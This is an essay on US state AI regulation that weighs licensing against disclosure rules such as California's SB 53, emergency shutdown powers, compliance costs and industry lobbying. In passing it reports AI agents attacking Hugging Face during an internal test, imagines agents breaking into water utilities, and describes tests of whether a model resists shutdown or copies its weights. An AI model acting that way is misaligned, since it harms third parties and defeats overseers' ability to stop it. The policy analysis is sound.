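The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would be 24 hours, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, so the contractor who found Harrow's flaw could report it herself.

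### Emergency shutdown orders

Under the November proposals, each developer would need a plan for shutting down its models, and an independent evaluator would check that the plan worked. The tests would have to cover whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy its weights to another computer, and whether an outsider could seize the shutdown controls. According to Al Bayan, the plans would include stopping training and disabling agents, and developers would coordinate them with cloud providers.

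The developer would be responsible for acting first. Suppose Dunmore's agents break into the control systems of dozens of water utilities, and Dunmore wants to study the problem for two days before stopping them. State officials could order Dunmore to act at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, so they might make Dunmore disable its agents but let customers keep using the model to draft emails.

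Dunmore would have to obey immediately, though it could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger passed, and Cal OES would then investigate what happened. These limits should make the power harder to abuse, but they depend on a court acting quickly.

Officials also have to know which model to stop. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so a shutdown power would have come too late. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. A shutdown order therefore offers little protection once a developer has published a model's weights.

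### A cap on automated AI research

The report also addresses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would disclose every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share they use for AI research done by AI. The state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable, but the report does not recommend doing so immediately.

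A cap on the share of chips used for automated research might not limit the amount of that research very well. With 100,000 chips and a 20 percent cap, Dunmore could use 20,000 for automated research. If it bought another 100,000 chips, it could use 40,000 without exceeding the cap.

Dunmore could also relabel the work, for example by calling it product development when a model writes training data for its successor. Wiblin argues that the law needs a definition of AI research that companies can't evade in this way.

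### When oversight becomes permission

The table applies the two questions to each measure.

| Measure | Status | May a developer proceed if it has no answer? | May it proceed after a "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, New York | From 2027 | Yes, once it has filed | Officials can't refuse on safety grounds |
| Voluntary verification, California | Enacted in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly audit, Illinois | From 2028 | Yes | Yes, though the audit may expose a violation |
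| State standards with compulsory verification, California | Proposed | Depends on how legislators write the law | Depends on the law, and possibly on a court |
| Emergency shutdown, California | Proposed | Yes | No, unless a court suspends the order |
| Cap on automated research, California | Proposed | Yes, unless the state has imposed a cap | Only below the cap |
| Licence | Not in force for frontier models in these states | No | No |

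An emergency shutdown power isn't licensing, even though a shutdown order could have a greater immediate effect than refusing a licence. Dunmore could train and release models without permission, and officials would need evidence of danger to stop it, whereas licensing would require Dunmore to provide evidence of safety before it started.

Compulsory verification is harder to classify, because the answer could depend on a few words in the bill. If Dunmore had to *undergo* an assessment before release, it could release the model afterwards whatever the verifier concluded. If it had to *pass* the assessment, it would need the verifier's approval to release the model, and a private organization would in effect be issuing licences. The governor's summary calls for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, which could mean either.

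Under the report's approach, a court could also require an individual company to get prior approval. According to Wiblin, if a developer can't show that it complies with the standards, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of any further development. Dunmore would then need to satisfy the court before continuing, while a competitor that had complied could proceed freely. Similarly, under the Voting Rights Act, an American judge who finds that a state has deliberately discriminated against voters can require the state to get approval before changing its election rules.

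Verifiers might also gain a veto that legislators didn't intend. Suppose the law required every large developer to have a licensed verifier, and all three qualified organizations declined to work with Dunmore. They might think its models were dangerous, or they might be too busy. Either way, Dunmore would have to stop. Letting the state assign a verifier would solve this problem and make the verifier more independent.

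### Supporters and opponents

Wiblin calls the plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, was more cautious. According to CalMatters, he said the company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation.

The campaign group AI Special Session supports the recommendations on its *Newsom* page but wants lawmakers to cap automated AI research immediately, because it may be too late to act once the danger is clear. Wiblin has a similar worry and thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin as early as summer 2027.

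If he is right, a standby power might be too slow. A quarterly report could describe research already three months old, and officials would still need time to decide on a cap. If he is wrong by several years, an immediate cap would hold back useful research, possibly including safety work, for little benefit. Quarterly reports would show how quickly automated research was growing, so there is a good case for requiring them whatever the state decides about a cap.

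President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to Kuang. Newsom's 2024 objection that regulation could create a false sense of security also applies to a licensed verifier's approval. The report tries to prevent audits from becoming "regulatory theater" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan, as Trump aides struggle*, 2026).

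Companies could also challenge a new law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that it compels speech, regulates conduct outside California, or denies them due process by letting officials shut down a model before a hearing. The Supreme Court rejected a similar due process argument in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). It let the city seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards if the city had made a mistake. But a court might be less willing to accept officials' word about a danger that is harder to recognize than rotten meat.

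### From recommendations to law

On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December, he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

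Newsom didn't name the four lawmakers. Wolffe points to two senators with relevant proposals. Josh Becker wants to regulate the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney wants state safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

The legislative calendar makes quick action unlikely. The previous session ended on 30 November, and its unfinished bills died. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra takes over as governor, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but he didn't mention the cap on automated research.

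A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If Becerra called a special session, a simple majority could pass a law that took effect about three months after the session ended. A bill would need two-thirds of both houses to take effect immediately. Democrats hold that many seats, but they might have to weaken the bill to keep all their members' votes.

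## Who gains power under licensing and under disclosure

California's November proposals might prevent a disaster, but they would also give state officials more control over the companies that build AI. Critics worry that officials could use their authority over developers to decide what the public may build or use. They also worry that large developers could get so far ahead that rivals and customers have to accept their terms. A single law can increase one of these powers while reducing the other. If officials could block Dunmore's models but not those of smaller companies, the state would gain power over Dunmore, which would lose some of its power over its rivals.

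The table compares licensing with California's disclosure rules and with the Illinois version, which adds a yearly audit.

| | Licensing | Disclosure (SB 53) | Disclosure with audits (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can say no to a release | The authority | Only the developer | Only the developer, though an auditor can criticise it later |
| Who holds the information | The developer and the authority | The developer; the public gets summaries, and Cal OES gets confidential reports | The same, plus the auditor |
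| What it costs to enter | Tests, an application and the wait for an answer | Reports, which are short for small developers | The same, plus an auditor's fees for large developers |
| What someone could abuse | Approval, refusal and delay | Vague promises, secrecy and selective lawsuits | The same, plus an auditor's friendship or hostility |
| How a developer can contest a decision | An appeal, usually while the model stays off the market | A defence in court, while the model stays on sale | A reply to the auditor, or a defence in court if the state sues |

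### Howard's argument against licensing

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, one of the best-known attacks on licensing, in reply to the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a pen that can't write a blackmail note. He concludes that a rule requiring safe models would let most people use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while the company's staff kept the full model.

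Under licensing, an AI company's staff could use its full model to build a better one, and the company's lead would grow. A newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing models. The board that granted permission might become the most powerful group in the world, so ambitious people would try to control it.

Companies already keep their best models to themselves for commercial reasons, so the gap that worries Howard already exists. Licensing would make it harder to close, particularly if the authority refused to let anyone publish a powerful model's weights. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves acknowledged the risks of regulatory capture and of entrenching large companies.

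As an alternative to licensing, Howard proposes regulating risky applications and requiring disclosure, arguing that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. This argument looks weaker after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Howard could reply that the test was itself a use of the model, but then a rule about use would have to cover what happens inside the labs.

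### Other licensed industries

American aviation shows how licensing can keep newcomers out. From 1938, an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly scheduled services between states, and existing airlines could argue that a route didn't need another carrier. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from new companies and granted none. Airlines that flew only within Texas or California didn't need the board's permission and charged much lower fares.

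But the board judged whether the market needed another airline, which has little to do with safety. Congress began removing that test in 1978 but kept the FAA's safety certification, and many new airlines started up. An AI licence that considered only safety would give incumbents fewer arguments against a newcomer.

Licensing could favour large companies. Small biotechnology firms discover many of America's new medicines, but they often sell them to a big drug company that can afford the final trials and has experience with the FDA. A small AI developer facing a long licensing review might sell itself to a large company such as Dunmore for the same reasons.

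Officials can also use licences to punish. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was reporting on Watergate, President Nixon said in a recorded conversation that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included Nixon's associates challenged the licences of two Florida stations owned by the paper's parent company. The stations kept their licences, but the company spent more than $1 million defending them.

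### The restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026

The federal government has shown that it can take an AI model off the market without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

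According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the government's letter didn't give specific details of its national security concern. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would probably work on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

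There were reasons to suspect that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The order also came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

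Concern about national security could also explain the order. Anthropic had itself described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly, and two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, allowing only a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security. He might have been able to tell if the government had published its criteria.

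The government then relaxed the rules for some users before others. In late June it let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, as Fortune (2026) reported. A bank on that list could use the model to look for security flaws in its own software before a rival bank that was not on the list.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), both companies objected to this case-by-case approach and wanted the administration to set out a regular process. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which wants a federal law, wrote that the administration was still "regularly preventing" releases based on unspecified criteria.

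Supporters of licensing can therefore argue that a veto already exists and that a statute would constrain it with published tests, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal. This argument is good only if the statute also limits the older powers. Otherwise Dunmore could get its licence and then lose its customers to an export order a month later. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, so an appeal might not help much.

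A shutdown power invites similar abuse. A governor who disliked how Dunmore's chatbot answered questions about an election could claim that the model was about to enable a cyberattack. Under California's proposal, Dunmore would have to obey a shutdown order at once, and a court might lift it only after the vote. But people would notice the shutdown, as they did when Fable 5 disappeared and developers found automated work frozen halfway through a task. A delayed licence attracts less attention because people don't miss a model they have never used. Officials could therefore probably abuse licensing power more often before anyone stopped them.

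### Does disclosure concentrate power less?

The argument for disclosure goes roughly like this:

1. No official can stop a release, so no official can demand a favour for allowing it.
2. Anyone can read the published documents, so officials and companies don't have all the information.
3. Newcomers don't have to wait for permission, and small ones have few duties.
4. A developer accused of breaking the rules can defend itself in court before it pays a fine.
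5. Disclosure therefore gives officials and large companies less power than licensing does.

The claim about favours is true of SB 53, although the Attorney General can still choose whom to sue. An official who wanted to threaten Dunmore could do so much more effectively with general laws such as the Unfair Competition Law, which would exist with or without SB 53, than with a $1 million penalty.

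Disclosure rules can also expand. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), California's Legislature has to pass a new law to change who SB 53 covers, while New York's law lets regulators write rules about how it works. That makes New York's law easier to update, but it also gives an unelected office more discretion. SB 53 centralises some power by stopping California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Developers avoid dozens of local regimes, but cities can't adopt stronger protections.

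The claim about shared information is only partly true. Bommasani and colleagues list competition among the benefits of transparency. For example, a hospital could compare a newcomer's test results with Dunmore's, and the newcomer could copy a safeguard that Dunmore had described. But under SB 53, only officials receive the incident reports and the summaries on internal use, and the public reports can be too vague to compare.

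The state can't do much with those confidential reports, since Cal OES has no power to block a model. The greater danger is that a few officials and a few large companies get used to settling problems privately. Voters and small developers outside those conversations wouldn't know what the officials had accepted from the large companies. Publishing the less sensitive facts after a fixed delay would reduce the problem.

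The clearest advantage of disclosure over licensing is the right to a hearing. OpenAI can keep selling its models while it fights California's lawsuit, whereas a company appealing against a refused licence usually can't sell its product until it wins. Whether disclosure also helps newcomers depends on what the paperwork costs.

### Compliance costs

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that SB 53 put startups at a disadvantage. This is a common objection to regulation. A company has to pay for lawyers and reports however little it sells, so the same expense hurts a small company more.

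The California Legislature's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 estimated the state's costs, including perhaps a few million dollars a year for Cal OES, but not developers' costs. The closest figures are for a similar federal rule, proposed under President Biden, that would have required developers of advanced models to file quarterly reports. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the Commerce Department expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this estimate much too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

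Rinehart puts lawyers' wages at $100.61 an hour, so 333 hours would cost about $33,500. The table uses that figure as the lower estimate for a developer with SB 53's lighter duties, and $815,500 as the lower estimate for a large frontier developer. The higher estimates rest on the assumptions that a large developer would need ten specialists at $400,000 each and $1 million of outside advice, and that a smaller one would spend a tenth as much.

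| Developer | Annual revenue | Duties | Lower estimate | Share of revenue | Higher estimate | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New startup | $20 million | Lighter | $33,500 | 0.17% | $500,000 | 2.5% |
| Below the line | $400 million | Lighter | $33,500 | 0.008% | $500,000 | 0.13% |
| Just above the line | $501 million | Full | $815,500 | 0.16% | $5 million | 1.0% |
| Dunmore | $20 billion | Full | $815,500 | 0.004% | $5 million | 0.025% |

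A developer just above the line pays about 40 times as much as Dunmore for each dollar of revenue. The real gap is probably smaller, because Dunmore would release more models and have more to report. On the higher estimate, crossing the line adds $4.5 million a year in costs. A company with a 20% profit margin would need another $22.5 million in sales to cover that, which is a burden but hardly a reason to stay small.

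The startup's percentage is higher, at 2.5 percent, but SB 53 covers a startup only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. If that training run costs $100 million, even $500,000 of paperwork adds half a percent to the cost.

Waiting for a licence could cost a newcomer far more. If the company with $400 million in revenue spends $40 million a month on staff and computers, a 60-day review would cost it $80 million, a fifth of its annual revenue, before it could sell the new model. Its staff could do some other useful work in the meantime, but the newcomer might have little else to sell, while Dunmore could keep selling its older models to millions of customers during its own review.

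Shortly before passing SB 53, legislators made it less burdensome for smaller companies by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company at the old threshold, $5 million in compliance costs would have been 5 percent of revenue.

Three business groups, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to the exemption for smaller companies because a small company can also build a dangerous model. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They are right about the danger, but covering small companies fully would also have raised costs for the large companies' rivals. The groups also thought a $1 million penalty was too high for a possible paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

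SB 53 includes one measure meant to widen access to computing, a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million, about a fortieth of the cost of a $100 million training run. The plan therefore won't do much for competition until the Legislature funds the cluster.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The choice of threshold also affects who has to comply. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why training compute was once a convenient measure for regulators. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, needed so many scarce chips and so much energy that regulators could see which companies were building larger models and roughly predict what those models could do. But developers have since found other ways to improve their models.

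*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10^26 operations.

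Even the amount of training compute is difficult to define. Suppose Dunmore uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model, 3 × 10^25 to have another model write practice problems for it, and 2 × 10^25 on a run that crashed. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if everything counts and 6 × 10^25 if only the successful run counts, so Dunmore's lawyers could argue that the model isn't covered. States might also count differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a threshold based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because a company could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

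One proposal is to regulate the company instead of individual models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion threshold is only an illustration. Officials would find a company's spending easier to follow than its training methods, and the rules could cover risks that don't come from any particular model, such as careless vetting of staff or the theft of a secret algorithm.

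American financial regulators often apply stricter rules to larger banks, since a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes more sense for the FDA to regulate each drug.

SB 53's heavier duties depend on both a model's compute and a company's revenue, but a well-funded laboratory can spend billions before it sells much. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and earned $100 million would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, while a $1 billion threshold for annual research spending would cover it fully. A startup that spent $300 million would be exempt under the spending threshold, even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

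A spending test therefore does more to spare small companies paperwork than to protect the public from the risks those companies create. Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic company-size thresholds for the same reason as the business groups, and because such thresholds can cover big companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only spending on advanced AI largely avoids the second problem. The first problem would get worse if training became much cheaper. A sensible compromise would be to apply the full duties above the spending line and keep SB 53's short reports and incident rules for any smaller developer whose model passes a compute threshold.

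### Industry support and OpenAI's change of position

Critics often treat support from the largest developers as a sign of regulatory capture. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025. It told legislators that the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and that without the law companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This was in Anthropic's interest, because a company that already publishes long safety reports loses little when its rivals have to publish them too. But the rivals most affected would be other large developers. Anthropic also praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which suggests that it wasn't trying to keep startups out.

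OpenAI's position on SB 53 in 2025 is less clear. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describe the company as a former opponent of the bill. OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom of 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), never names the bill or asks him to veto it. The letter asks California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already had a federal agreement.

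The request would have removed most of SB 53's force for OpenAI. A company could sign a code without following it, and California would have had to rely on Brussels or Washington to notice a violation. The European code also lets companies publish much less than SB 53 does. It is fair to say that OpenAI opposed separate state duties like those in SB 53, but the letter alone doesn't show that it campaigned against the bill.

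Lehane also wanted smaller developers exempt from state rules that large companies could bear more easily, so OpenAI wasn't asking California to burden startups either.

By 2026 OpenAI was asking for more regulation. It published a plan for federal rules on 2 June, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", as Engadget reported, and asked California to strengthen it. In September it backed four California bills, including bills on safety assessments and auditors, and called for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Google and Anthropic have also published plans for federal legislation.

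The August request deserves more suspicion than support for SB 53, because the monitoring and cybersecurity that OpenAI asked for are expensive. The company has said its own improvements of this kind caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that large companies may be able to absorb those costs when competitors can't. Startups could meet a reporting requirement cheaply but might find it expensive to monitor every training run.

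The request may still be sincere and justified. OpenAI had just seen what its agents could do without enough monitoring, and a startup's agents could also attack someone. Legislators could reduce the effect on competition by limiting the most expensive duties to large developers, or by helping small ones pay for shared monitoring tools.

Capture can also happen through hiring, since the same few experts move between the labs, the groups that study them and government offices like Cal OES. An official who hopes to work at a lab might go easy on it, but an agency with nobody who understood the labs would have to rely on what they said. The risk of capture is much greater under licensing, because a company gains far more from leniency from an official who can refuse its model than from one who only reads its incident reports.

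The executive branch is considering letting the industry partly regulate itself. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organization, modelled on those in American finance, that would write and enforce binding rules for all frontier developers. Companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The main criticisms are that the industry would capture the organization or that its rules would be stifling. If Dunmore and Harrow helped run it, a new developer would have to follow rules written partly by its competitors.

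### The power that disclosure leaves with the labs

SB 53 gives officials little power to abuse partly because it leaves the important decisions with developers. Dunmore's managers decide which risks to test for, how much danger to accept and when to release a model. Voters can't remove Dunmore's chief executive the way they can remove a governor who misuses licensing powers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it. Disclosure can embarrass a company that does this but can't make it keep a commitment it is free to rewrite.

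State safety standards would take some of that discretion away from developers. Officials would gain power over the content of the standards, but they would have to apply the same published rules to Dunmore and Harrow, so favouring one company would be harder than under case-by-case licensing. Audits would help enforce the standards, as long as the auditors didn't depend on the companies for their income.

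None of this would do much about Howard's main worry, which is the advantage a company gets from keeping its most powerful model to itself. If Dunmore used an unreleased model to design better products than anyone else could, SB 53 would require it to send Cal OES a summary of any catastrophic risks it had assessed, but its competitors and customers might not know the model existed.
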